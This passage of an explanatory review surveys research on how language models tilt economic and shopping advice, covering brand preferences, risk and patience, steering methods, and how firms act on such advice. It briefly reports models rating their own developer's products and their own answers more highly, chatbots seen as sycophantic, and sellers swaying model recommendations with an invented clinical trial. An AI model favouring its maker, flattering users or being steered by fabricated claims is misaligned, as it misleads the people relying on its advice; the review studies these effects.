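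The index is a poor guide to which models are most biased, because it counts only products that a model named at least once. A model that always split its recommendations evenly between Apple and Microsoft would score 0. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.90 for mutual funds, lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.96, but its recommendations were still extremely concentrated. It named only 12 funds in the whole experiment, and the highest possible score with 12 funds is 11/12, or about 0.92. A score of 0.90 therefore means that a single fund received around nine-tenths of the money or more.

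Sensible advice would also produce a high index for stocks. Apple and Microsoft are among the most valuable companies in the world, so an investor who held every stock in proportion to its market value would own a lot of both. To show a bias, we would have to compare the models' recommendations with those proportions, but the index measures how far they are from equal amounts in every stock.

A saver who asks for stock tips may get Apple, but models give more conventional advice when the question doesn't ask for individual stocks. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cody Collier put everyday questions to 65 models from 30 companies. When Collier asked where to invest $10,000, 98% of the answers that named something recommended an index fund, which spreads the money over a whole market. *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* (Vereckey)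 reports that models encourage people to save more, diversify and take less risk as they age, though they often adjust poorly to shocks such as unemployment.

Collier's experiment is one person's work and has not been peer reviewed, but an independent recount of the data found the same pattern with slightly different figures. When Collier told the models to avoid the obvious answer, they converged on the same second answer. Giving them specific details about the user's situation did change their answers, as did giving them a random number to choose with.

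### Famous brands and unknown rivals

Language models can show a similar tilt when they recommend products to shoppers. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine with invented names. When all ten had the same price, rating, number of reviews and description, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. If the name made no difference, they would have chosen it about 67 times.

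The preference mostly disappeared once the products differed. In head-to-head comparisons, the models chose the real brand only 2% to 5% of the time when its specifications were clearly worse. Chu and Hou then gave the invented brand gradually larger advantages. On average, the models chose it half the time when it had a rating 0.075 stars higher, a price 7.3% lower or 1.6 times as many reviews. The researchers found the same pattern for USB cables and batteries, where customers can compare quality more easily than with skin cream.

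The models differed widely around this average. At the smallest rating advantage Chu and Hou tested, apparently about a tenth of a star, the invented brand beat the famous one 92% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude.

Choosing the famous brand can be reasonable when nothing else differs. An established name is some evidence of quality, because a company with many customers has more to lose from selling a bad product. Most shoppers would probably do the same if they recognized one name and had never heard of the other nine. It becomes a problem when every model always breaks ties this way, because an equally good new brand is never recommended and has a harder time winning its first customers.

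Chu and Hou also found that a seller can beat the famous brand without improving the product. When they added an invented clinical trial to the description of one unknown product and left its specifications unchanged, the product won 73% of the time on average. The claim had the same effect as a rating 0.17 stars higher. The product won 51% of the time with social proof, such as praise from customers, and only 12% with warnings about limited stock. Bolder clinical claims swayed GPT-4o mini more, whereas moderate claims swayed Claude most and the boldest had little effect on it.

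The advantage disappeared when every unknown brand made the same kind of claim. The last column of the table takes the recommendations the famous brand lost and divides them equally among the brands that made a claim, since unknown brands that made none got no recommendations.

| Unknown brands with a clinical claim | Share of recommendations for the famous brand | Average share for each brand with a claim |
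|---|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 100% | none |
| 1 of 9 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 of 9 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 of 9 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 of 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, because each brand gains by making the claim but the gain almost disappears when all of them do. The comparison doesn't quite fit, since the unknown brands did slightly better when all of them made the claim than when none did. They would be worse off only if making the claims cost them money, for example through lawsuits over invented trials. Customers lose the most, since they are shown more false claims and still mostly end up with the famous brand.

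Real shoppers usually give a model more information than a list of ten identical products. Search Engine Journal's *62% Of AI Brand Recommendations Vanish After One Buyer Question* reports a study by the research firm Clovion AI, which ran 69,120 conversations with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini about business software and financial technology. When the researchers repeated a question such as "best CRM tools?", the models kept 90% of the brands on their list. When they added "for a small team", the models kept only 28%, and adding "for a large enterprise" had almost the same effect. Clovion AI is a company in this business, and it later corrected misplaced decimal points in an early draft of the study.

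A model can lean strongly towards particular brands even if its exact answer changes each time. *AI brand or product recommendations are extremely inconsistent* (Neerman, 2026) describes a SparkToro experiment in which 600 volunteers ran nearly 3,000 prompts and almost never got the same list twice. This doesn't necessarily contradict Clovion's 90%, because a list counts as different even if only one of its ten brands changes or the same brands appear in a new order.

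Clovion found that a few words about the buyer replaced most of the brands that models recommended, so models can respond to context. Yet in Romasanta and colleagues' strategy study, descriptions of the company barely changed the recommended strategy. "For a small team" rules out software built for large corporations, but "start-up" rules out neither of the two strategies on offer. This supports the suspicion that the descriptions gave the models too little reason to change their advice, though the difference could also mean that models know more about software than about strategy.

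Some models may also favour the company that made them. Tech Trenches' *The Bias Lives in the Weights* describes a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o and Gemini rated job candidates, security tools and medical chatbots, and gave higher ratings to options connected with their own developer. When the researchers told a model that a competitor had made it, the model favoured that competitor instead. Queen and Zou found that models also prefer their own answers when acting as judges, and this was one of only three effects that had grown stronger in newer models. A company that asks a model which AI vendor to choose should probably get a second opinion from a person.

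## Where do these tilts come from, and can they be changed?

A model that recommends differentiation or splits a pot evenly could have picked up that lean from the text it learned to predict, from alignment training, or from published economics that it recalls when a question looks familiar. The source matters for changing the answer, because rewording a question may avoid a recalled answer, but a lean that comes from training may persist however the question is worded.

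### The text and the training that follows it

Evidence on whether the tilts come from pre-training text is mostly indirect. Cook and colleagues name this text as a source of models' preferences but don't test it. A good test would give a model the same menus right after pre-training and again after alignment training. Romasanta and colleagues attribute the strategy leans to models repeating what sounds good in business writing. That explanation needs the same test.

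Tilts can still change after pre-training. In the fifty-model survey, the standard Llama 3 8B put far more into the index fund than a modified version did. Both learned from the same pre-training text, so the difference must come from something that happened later.

Alignment training is an obvious possible source of these tilts. Cook and colleagues suspect that it makes models impatient because human raters prefer direct replies without follow-up questions. Their job-search experiment fits this idea. Most models had an average discount factor between about 0.2 and 0.8, so a dollar in the next round was worth only 20 to 80 cents now. But in the patience test by Fish and colleagues, most models were willing to wait for annual interest rates below 8%, which is hard to reconcile with general impatience.

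### Training a model to behave well

Ouyang and colleagues have the most direct evidence that alignment training affects caution. They first compared models using Enkrypt AI's December 2024 safety ranking and found a weak tendency for safer models to be more cautious. The safety ranking explained about 9% of the variation in the caution ranking when caution was measured by the models' self-ratings, and 8% when it was measured with the index fund. Because safe and unsafe models also differ in many other ways, the researchers then changed the training themselves.

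The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B, a small Qwen 2.5 model and Mistral 7B, meaning they trained the finished models further on a small set of examples. The set had 178 pairs of answers, about 60 each on harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. Each pair contained a good and a bad reply to the same question. If a user asks how to build a bomb, for example, the good reply refuses and the bad one gives instructions. The researchers then repeated the tests of risk attitude, and Mistral 7B changed the most.

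| Test | Mistral 7B before | After training on all 178 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating, 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Stake out of $10 | $5.65 | $1.05 |
| Stake out of $100 | $58.75 | $0 |
| Coin tosses, 1 (safest) to 6 | 4.05 | 2.00 |
| Index fund, 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 3.49 |

Training on any one of harmlessness, helpfulness or honesty was enough to make Mistral call itself risk-averse every time. The word "risk" in the training examples can't explain this, because it appears in some of the harmlessness examples but not in the other two sets.

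To combine the five models, Ouyang and colleagues gave each one an ethics score, the share of ethics questions it answered correctly. When the score was 10 points higher, risk appetite was lower by 2% to 8% of the task's full scale, depending on the task. The largest drop was in the bet, where the stake fell by about 81 cents out of $10.

The slope is estimated from only five models. Asking each question 500 times makes each model's average more precise but doesn't increase the number of models. Mistral's score rose by about 47 points and its stake fell by $4.60. GPT-4o already scored between 92% and 98% on the three topics, and neither its ethics score nor its risk-taking changed much. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of further alignment training on a model like GPT-4o. The researchers expect that OpenAI, with internal access to the model, could shift GPT-4o's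 caution, but they had no way to test this.

Mistral is also an odd starting point. Before the training it scored 56% on harmlessness, 50% on helpfulness and 47% on honesty, which is about what random guessing would give if the test asks which of two answers is better. Some of the later improvement may therefore come from learning to recognise the preferred style of answer. The training also lowered Mistral's score on the sentiment part of a general ability test from 70% to 17%, while its IQ score barely changed. Training the same models on 178 pairs about an unrelated subject, such as cooking, would show how much of the new caution comes from the ethics content and how much from any small amount of extra training.

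Companies also align their models with far more data and more steps. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. Developers usually follow this with training on people's ratings, which could make models more cautious, less cautious or leave their caution unchanged.

### Can a prompt undo the caution?

Ouyang and colleagues next told each version of Mistral to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse before it placed its bet. The table shows the average stake out of $10.

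| Version of Mistral 7B | Told to be risk-loving | Told to be risk-neutral | Told to be risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $8.16 | $7.16 | $1.78 |
| Trained on harmlessness only | $9.00 | $4.39 | $0.10 |
| Trained on all three | $0 | $0 | $0 |

They conclude that alignment creates a lasting caution that prompts can't easily override. That is true of the version with all three kinds of training, but the harmlessness version followed the instructions more closely than the original did, and it staked the most of any version when told to love risk. A model that stakes nothing whatever the instruction may also have lost some of its ability to follow instructions, which would be a different problem from caution. In the index-fund task, the same model invested between 3.4 and 3.9 out of 10 under all three instructions.

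### What the extra training did to forecasts

The extra training also lowered the forecasts of capital spending that Mistral made from companies' earnings calls. The average score, where 0 means no change, fell from 0.124 to 0.050 after harmlessness training and to 0.001 after training on all three topics. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that too much alignment makes a model systematically underestimate companies' investment plans.

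They also compared the forecasts with companies' later spending. The original model's scores had a weak but statistically significant link with spending two quarters later (coefficient 0.06). The coefficient was 0.53 after honesty training, but 0.30 and no longer statistically significant after training on all three. The researchers infer that a little alignment improves forecasts but too much makes them worse.

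However, the coefficients are a poor measure of accuracy. If one model's scores were always a tenth of another's, its coefficient would be ten times as large, although both sets of scores would contain the same information. Training shrank the average score, so it may well have shrunk the spread too. The statistical model also explained 87.3% of the variation in spending whichever version of Mistral supplied the scores.

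Caution may not be the reason the forecasts fell. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the exercise with all five models on 500 transcripts, asking them to answer as an outside investor or as a manager. In both roles, the original models forecast more spending and the fully trained ones forecast almost no change. This includes GPT-4o, whose choices between gambles had hardly changed. If training lowered GPT-4o's forecasts without changing its attitude to risk, there must be another cause. The trained models may have found no relevant information more often, which is also scored as zero.

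Word counts also fit this explanation. The more often words such as "honest" and "principled" appeared in a transcript, the better the fully trained model's score predicted later spending, but these words made no clear difference for the original model. Training on ethics questions may have narrowed the kind of text Mistral could base a forecast on.

### Recalling the textbook

Some models recognise the experiment. In early tests by Cook and colleagues, many immediately identified the job-search question as McCall's model. Gemma 3 and Phi 4 both confused the dictator game with the ultimatum game. Phi 4 recalled how people behave in experiments and offered 40%. Gemma recalled the theory of selfish players and offered nothing, explaining, "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing." Both models drew on the same field but gave very different answers, so recall alone can't explain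 which way a model leans. Training probably affects which part of the literature a model draws on.

The researchers tried to keep the models from recalling the theory by describing the job search as the sale of a good or of a financial asset that pays dividends. The estimated discount factor was 0.46 higher in the job version than in the financial version for Mistral Small 3.1, and 0.52 lower for OLMo 2. Cook and colleagues suggest that recognition caused these changes, which would mean that knowing the theory made Mistral much more patient and OLMo much less, but they allow for other explanations. A job and a financial asset differ in ways besides how well economists know them, and a model may reasonably treat them differently.

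### Preferences inside the model

Researchers can also look for a tilt in a model's internal activity. Each layer of a model represents the text as a long list of numbers, and some concepts correspond to a direction in those numbers. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a concept by moving the numbers forward or backward along its direction.

Leng and Nguyen found such a direction for risk. They collected the internal activity behind risk-averse and risk-seeking answers and trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The resulting scale reliably ranked the models' choices between lotteries from most cautious to most daring. When the researchers pushed a model towards risk-seeking, its discount rate also fell, so it became more patient. Among people, by contrast, those who are more risk-averse tend to be more patient.

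Because of this link, a company that makes a model bolder may also make it more patient without meaning to, and alignment training that makes a model cautious could make it less patient. Ouyang and colleagues measured only attitudes to risk, so their experiment can't show whether this happens.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for time preference inside Qwen3 4B. In activation patching, one of their methods, researchers run a model on two prompts with different time horizons, copy one component's activity from the first run into the second, and check whether the answer changes. If it does, that component helps cause the choice. Their methods for locating the preference all pointed to layers 17 to 35, especially one part of layer 24. Time horizons from seconds to centuries formed an ordered series of clusters there. Between the user's message and the model's reply, this range collapsed into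 a choice between short term and long term.

The model's lean toward short-term or long-term answers was easiest to detect at layer 26, where a classifier could read it with 99.2% accuracy, but pushing the model's internal activity changed it most effectively at layers 19 to 22. At layer 22, a strong push multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, which is roughly a rise from 54% to 80%. Pushing slightly harder made the model's writing worse. The same layers also encoded the reliability of a chain of reasoning, which is unrelated to patience, so they aren't dedicated to patience alone.

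The study covers one small model, Qwen3 4B, and the researchers call their evidence on steering suggestive. The model's estimated discount rate also rose sevenfold when they changed how they asked the questions. Steering the model internally shifts its choices from a starting point set by the prompt, so the same steering may produce a patient answer to one question and an impatient answer to another.

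### Personas, disguises and control vectors

Cook and colleagues compared three ways of steering open-weight models in the same games.

The simplest way to change a tilt is to give the model a persona, a description of a person whose role it should take. One study used 60 fictional Americans from a set published by the chip company NVIDIA, such as a 54-year-old secretary, and collected about 25,000 answers from each model. The personas explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers in the dictator game. Gemma 3 offered nothing without a persona but often shared when it had one, though it shared less when the persona had a degree in business, education or science. In the other models, the personas explained at most 6% of the variation. When Mistral Small 3.1 played an accountant named Kathleen, the persona changed its explanation more than its choice. It offered 45% and justified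 the offer in an accountant's language.

Disguising a problem means changing its story but keeping its mathematics. In one disguised version of the dictator game, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount, but if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at full price anyway. Any discount is therefore a gift, and in this version Llama 4's offers fell to zero. Finding disguises that worked took much trial and error. Few users could disguise their own problems, because a manager who wants help with bonuses, for example, has to say that the money is for her employees.

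A control vector changes the model's internal activity, as in the studies of risk and time. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed by a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent". They averaged the differences in internal activity between the paired prompts to get a direction from fairness to self-interest, then added more or less of it while the model answered.

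| Method | Dictator game | Job search |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Strong effect on Gemma 3, little on other models | Explains 6% of the variation at most |
| Disguise | Offers usually fall towards zero | Changes patience in different directions in different models |
| Control vector | Moves offers towards zero or towards half | Works on Phi 4 but not on Gemma 3 |

The control vectors derived only from the currency version also worked on the ordinary dictator game. At extreme strengths, they pushed Gemma 3 towards equal shares. In the job search, they varied Phi 4's patience widely but never raised its discount factor above about 0.85, which the researchers consider lower than a typical person's. Some preferences may be spread too widely through a model for a single direction to capture.

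Personas are a weak test of what a prompt can do, because a biography only hints at a preference. Direct instructions had larger effects in other studies. Before its extra training, Mistral staked $1.78 when told to avoid risk and $8.16 when told to love it. A user who wants a certain attitude is therefore better off describing it directly than describing a person who might have it.

### Training a chosen attitude to risk

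Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a particular β. They used their formula to calculate how far apart the logits for A and B should be on each training menu at that β, then adjusted the model until its own gaps were close to these. This training changes the model itself, so the new attitude remains when the prompt changes, unlike the effect of an instruction in the prompt.

On new menus, the copy trained towards a β of 0.0045 came within about 1% of its target. The copy trained towards 0.0001, or almost no risk aversion, missed by 13%, but this matters little in practice. On the earlier choice between portfolios returning 5% and 10%, the untrained model takes the riskier one about 47% of the time. The estimates imply that the first copy would take it about 67% of the time and the second more than 99%.

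The training also reduced position bias. When both options were the same portfolio, the score for treating them equally rose from 0.836 to about 0.99 in both copies. But adding a useless third option affected the more cautious copy's choices more than the original's. Its score on this test was 0.800, down from the original's 0.920.

Both targets are below Llama's original β of 0.0091, so the experiment shows that training can make this model bolder but doesn't test whether training can make it more cautious. The test menus were new but still offered two portfolios, each with a return and a standard deviation. Buchanan and Foster leave open whether an attitude learned from such menus would carry over to other kinds of decisions, or to a model that reasons at length before choosing.

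### What a user can change without the model's developer

A user can remove a tilt most easily when she can state her preference as a number or a rule. In the patience test by Fish and colleagues, for example, most models nearly always chose correctly once they were given the interest rate to use. She can probably do the same for risk by stating the lowest return she would accept for a project of a given riskiness. She can also handle position bias by asking twice, with the options reversed the second time, and distrusting any answer that changes.

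The tilt toward sharing is harder to control. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 still recommended an even split when reminded that the client wanted as many points as possible. For a negotiation, choosing a different model may work better than rewriting the prompt. The tilts in business strategy may be the hardest to remove, since there is no single number for how much a company should value being distinctive, and longer descriptions of the company barely changed the advice.

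The stronger methods need more access to the model. Control vectors change a model's internal activity, so in practice they require an open-weight model. Buchanan and Foster's training also requires one, because it compares the model's logits with a target. Some closed models allow a simpler kind of fine-tuning through a commercial service, which Ouyang and colleagues used with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They found that fine-tuning a model for one purpose can shift its attitude to risk as a side effect.

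Any of these corrections may stop working when the provider changes the model. Ouyang and colleagues warn that a silent update could upset a strategy a firm had built around a model's attitude to risk. They didn't measure such an update, but differences between named versions show how one could change a decision. Judging by their discount rates, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would accept the project described earlier, which returns $150 after five years, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview would reject it.

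A user may not know that the model has changed. Buchanan and Foster set out to test models with stable version names, but the name they list for Google's model ends in "latest", which could refer to a different model a few months later. Users who download an open-weight model can keep the same copy indefinitely. Others can request a dated version where the provider offers one, and rerun the same few dozen test menus after every change.

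## Do people and firms act on the tilted advice?

A tilt in a model's advice matters only if someone acts on it. Researchers can measure how far people follow advice by asking for a decision before and after they see it. Suppose a manager plans to spend $100,000 on a new product, a model recommends $140,000, and she settles on $120,000. She has moved halfway to the recommendation. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) uses this method in an online game where participants, acting as city managers, make a forecast, get a chance to receive advice, and then submit a final forecast.

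But the manager may have moved towards the recommendation because it contained good information, and advice without a tilt might have moved her just as far. To measure the effect of the tilt itself, an experiment has to give some people tilted advice and others the same advice with the tilt removed.

### Biased advice in a small market

Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025), in *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, ran such an experiment with 129 people in the UK. The advice came from a formula rather than a language model, though they told participants that the adviser, like ChatGPT, would not always give the same answer.

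The participants played in groups of three for 25 rounds. Each ran a firm that chose how much to produce, from 0 to 100 units. The price was 100 minus the group's total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. If each firm chooses its most profitable output given what the others do, each produces 24.75 units and earns about 613 a round. If each produces only 16.5 units, the price rises and each earns about 817. Producing too little therefore hurts customers in the same way as the high prices that models charged in the pricing games.

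In each round after the first, the formula calculated each firm's best output if its rivals repeated their last choices, then added a little random noise. Some groups got no advice. In some, each firm got its own recommendation, and in others, all three firms got the average of the individual recommendations. In the last version, each firm got its own recommendation minus 8.25 units, the gap between 24.75 and 16.5, and participants weren't told about the subtraction. The table gives the final-round results implied by the regressions.

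| Advice | Output per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 435 |
| Individual, unbiased | 24.9 | 591 |
| Shared, unbiased | 27.5 | 448 |
| Individual, biased | 21.5 | 700 |

The fairest comparison is between the two kinds of individual advice. The bias lowered output by 3.4 units, or 41% of the amount subtracted. That percentage understates the bias's effect, because the formula recommends a higher output when a firm's rivals produce less. Three firms that always followed the biased advice exactly would average about 20.6 units, 4.1 below the unbiased level, and the observed drop was about four fifths of that. The estimate of the drop is very uncertain, with a margin of error of about 3.3 units either way, because there were only about eleven groups for each kind of advice. The difference in profit between the two kinds of advice could be due to chance.

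Few participants copied the recommended number. Those given biased advice chose numbers about 6.5 units away from their recommendation on average throughout the game, some above it and some below. A group's average can follow a bias even when its members treat the advice only as a rough guide.

Participants moved closer to their own unbiased recommendations over time, but not to the shared ones. This may have been reasonable, because an average of three recommendations fits each firm less well than its own. Rebholz and colleagues also suggest that the word "individual" made the advice seem better or more personal, although participants rated their trust in the algorithm about equally in every version. No group received advice that was both shared and biased, so the experiment can't show whether giving every firm the same biased advice would have lowered output further. Rebholz and colleagues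 cite a 2025 pricing experiment by Hunold and Werner in which shared advice did help sellers collude.

The biased individual advice is a reasonable stand-in for a language model's tilt. Each firm got a different number that seemed to be its own, but all the numbers were biased in the same direction. The experiment made the biased advice easy to follow, though, because it raised the firms' profits, which they saw after every round. With such fast feedback, firms might stop following advice that lost them money, whereas a company that chooses the wrong strategy may wait years for a clear result.

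### Small businesses in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied the real business decisions of 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, from fast-food joints to poultry farms. They randomly chose 322 owners to receive a free WhatsApp assistant built on GPT-4 and gave the others a business training guide. Of the 322 owners with the assistant, 275 used it, and the group received an average of about 24 suggestions per owner.

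In surveys over the next two months, access to the assistant made no detectable difference to average revenue and profit. But the effect differed by prior performance, a split the researchers had planned in advance to test. Owners whose businesses had been performing below the median did about 8% worse than similar owners without the assistant, while those above the median did about 15% better. The final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in *Management Science*, reports a loss of nearly 10%. The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain, whose confidence interval just includes zero.

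Owners may have acted on the advice even though its average effect was near zero. Otis and colleagues compared the text of the advice with the owners' own descriptions of recent changes to their businesses. After adjusting for the words in an owner's questions, they found that a word that appeared in the advice was 2.8 percentage points more likely to appear in the description. Some owners may only have borrowed the assistant's vocabulary, but there were also differences in what they said they had done.

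Among the weaker businesses, about 51% of owners with the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with about 39% of those without it. Discounts and advertising reduce profits if they don't bring in enough extra customers. The owners of stronger businesses more often described changes specific to their situation, such as finding another power source during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe.

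The two groups had asked similar questions and received similar suggestions, so the difference seems to have come from which suggestions they carried out. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026) argue in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* that weaker performers lacked the judgement to filter out generic advice. A lack of money could also explain part of the difference, because a struggling owner can cut prices without any savings, while a new product usually needs some investment. The trial didn't vary judgement or savings, so it can't separate the two explanations.

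Pass-through is hard to express as a single share, because someone who gets two dozen suggestions picks a few, and the picks may lean differently from the list. Romasanta and colleagues found that models almost always recommend differentiation over low prices, yet the weaker Kenyan owners responded to a model's advice by lowering their prices. The Kenyan trial compared an assistant with a training guide, not a tilted assistant with an untilted one. It shows that model advice can change what small firms do, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from the model's leanings.

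### Convincing advice that changes nothing

People can rate an adviser highly without following its advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) asked participants to decide on a donation, with real money at stake, after discussing it with a chatbot or another person, or without any advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. In the chat logs, the chatbots also offered more facts and justified their recommendations more often. But donations were about the same in all three groups.

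Participants also rated the chatbots as more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter or agree, which may be part of the reason. An adviser who helps someone defend the decision she already favours can seem very convincing without changing it. People may also have firmer views about giving to charity than about pricing a new product. The result suggests that trust ratings are a poor measure of pass-through, since the ratings differed here without a difference in decisions.

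### Writing instructions for an agent

When a model acts as an agent, the person cannot reject its choice afterward, so one might expect the tilt to affect the outcome in full. Imas, Lee and Misra tested this in *Agentic Interactions* (2026). Participants wrote instructions for agents that would negotiate the price of a used Toyota Camry with other participants' agents, and each participant wrote instructions for both the buyer and the seller. If the talks failed, the seller could trade in the car for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so they were bargaining over the $4,000 difference. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked and earned a larger bonus if their agents did better.

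The results varied at least as much as those of negotiations between people. They should have varied less if the model's defaults had decided the outcome. The writers' characteristics, including gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, even though the agents never received this information. Measures based on the text explained about 63%. Using better models made little difference.

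People still influence an agent's decisions, but earlier, when they write its instructions. Many negotiations ended in an even split, which fits the models' lean towards equal division, although human bargainers often split evenly too. Imas and colleagues also found that people differ greatly in what they call machine fluency, the ability to write instructions that make an agent pursue one's goals. Vaguer instructions probably leave more of the model's tilt in the agent's decisions.

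All the participants had the same goal and a bonus for reaching it. A company that delegates purchasing may have several goals and forget to mention one, such as keeping a supplier in business. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan (2026).

### Who asks, and for what

Many people now ask AI models for advice about money. In a survey reported in *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), 48% of American respondents had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the past three months, and another 38% had considered it. The respondents came from an online survey platform, whose members may be more comfortable with such tools than other people.

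The survey also asked respondents to write requests for advice on spending and investing. The researchers used 952 people's requests to simulate the lives of 1,000 people who followed GPT-5.2's answers every year from age 22. On average, the advice put about 65% of their savings into shares, close to the proportion that GPT-4o put into the index fund in the survey of fifty models. GPT-5.2 also added much that people had not requested. Only 6% of respondents mentioned keeping money readily available, but 83% of the answers did.

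Requests written by men led to about 5% more wealth at retirement than those written by women, partly because the model recommended fewer shares to women. To explain the gap in recommended shares, Choukhmane and colleagues added "I am a man" or a similar label at random to requests that didn't mention gender. About a third of that gap came from the label alone and the rest from differences in what men and women wrote.

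These results assume that people follow all of the model's advice. Choukhmane told MIT Sloan that "we know very little" about whether people act on it. Someone who saves half as much as the model suggests, or sells her shares after a crash, would end up with a different amount of wealth.

The evidence on firms is thinner. The Kenyan trial gives a rare breakdown of what business owners ask an AI assistant. About 20% of their questions were mainly about business ideas and opportunities, about 15% were about farming, and smaller shares were about topics such as finance, planning and marketing. But these owners had free access and regular reminders, so the trial doesn't show how many would have asked for strategic advice on their own.

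None of this is a good measure of how many firms use models for strategy. General adoption figures don't measure this either, because they count a firm that uses a model to tidy its emails the same as one that asks a model whether to enter a new market. A useful survey would ask managers whether they consulted a model on each of their last few major decisions, and whether the answer changed the plan.

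### What raises and lowers pass-through

People who doubt themselves rely more on a model's advice. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), 200 participants could ask a model for help on four occasions. They did so 81% of the time, and 16 people never asked. Those with less confidence in their own ability or more confidence in the model asked more often and submitted plans closer to its advice. These are correlations, but they suggest that tilted advice most influences people who feel least able to judge it. Lack of time probably also makes people more likely to follow tilted advice, since checking advice takes longer than accepting it.

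Business experience doesn't guarantee protection against tilted advice. After a 2023 experiment, the consulting firm BCG warned that the persuasiveness of generative AI makes it hard to notice when the tool doesn't suit a task.

How a firm uses the model also matters. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) distinguishes an adviser, which makes a proposal for a person to accept or reject; a coach, which comments on the person's own proposal; and a delegate, which acts by itself. A coach probably passes on less of its tilt than an adviser, because the person has to commit to a plan before seeing the model's reaction.

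A firm's own data should reduce the effect of tilted advice on its decisions. Suppose a model recommends a premium product, but sales records show that a quarter of customers left after the last price rise. A manager who has seen the records has a reason to reject the advice, and adding them to the prompt may lead the model to change it. Budgets set a harder limit, since a firm with $2 million can't carry out a $10 million plan.

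A board can also stop a plan, but none of these experiments included one, so its effect is untested. Directors who know the customers may notice that the advice is generic, but those who put the plan into a chatbot before the meeting may get the same recommendation and take it as independent support. Asking a second model has the same problem when the models share a tilt, as they do towards differentiation. The second opinion will usually make the manager more confident without giving her new information.

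## What would the same tilts do across thousands of firms?

No one has yet observed an economy in which thousands of firms plan with the same few models. Buchanan and Foster argue that when many delegated choices interact in one market, a model's attitude to risk affects where resources go, as well as the outcomes for individual users. Any estimate of the size of this effect depends on assumptions, such as how many firms consult a model and how closely they follow its advice.

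### How many firms would choose differently

Suppose 10,000 firms each choose between a distinctive product at a higher price and a standard product at a low one, and half would pick the distinctive product without advice. Suppose also that 40% of the firms ask a model, that the model recommends the distinctive product 95% of the time, and that the pass-through is 30%. The firms that ask then move 30% of the way from their own choices to the model's. The share of all firms choosing the distinctive product is

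share = own share + users × pass-through × (model's share − own share)

or 50% + 0.4 × 0.3 × (95% − 50%) = 55.4%. That is 540 more firms than without the model. Even a nearly unanimous model moves the total by only about five percentage points, because most firms either don't ask or don't follow. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Firms that ask | Pass-through | Share choosing the distinctive product | Extra firms in 10,000 |
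|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50.5% | 45 |
| 40% | 30% | 55.4% | 540 |
| 80% | 40% | 64.4% | 1,440 |
| 40%, letting the model decide | 100% | 68.0% | 1,800 |

The result depends just as much on what firms would have chosen without the model. If 80% of them would choose the distinctive product anyway, the same model adds only 180 firms to that group. Managers may well share the model's lean already. To find out, a researcher would have to put the strategy questions to managers who have no access to a model.

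### Errors that don't cancel

A tilt pushes many firms in the same, predictable direction. Models also make unpredictable mistakes, such as overestimating next year's demand, and these can spread to many firms too.

Suppose each of 10,000 firms forecasts the growth of its market, and its error has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the errors are independent, some firms guess too high and others too low, and the average error across all firms has a standard deviation of only 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give the formula for errors that are partly shared:

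variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here N is the number of firms, σ is the standard deviation of each firm's error and ρ is the average correlation between two firms' errors. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. With 10,000 firms and a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 0.00009 + 0.1, so the standard deviation is about 0.32, and adding another million firms would hardly reduce it. The average across the 10,000 firms is therefore only about as accurate as the average across ten independent firms.

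A model can make each user's forecast more accurate while making the average forecast across all firms less accurate. Suppose 40% of firms take a weighted average of their own forecast (70%) and a model's forecast (30%), and that the model's error also has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent of theirs. The standard deviation of each user's error falls from 1 to √(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.76. But for the error in the average forecast of all 10,000 firms, it rises from 0.01 to about 0.12, because 4,000 of them share the model's error. No single firm could see this problem in its own results. If the model's forecast is too high, thousands of firms build too much capacity in the same year.

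If firms use different models, the effect depends on whether those models make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single forecaster with some noise.

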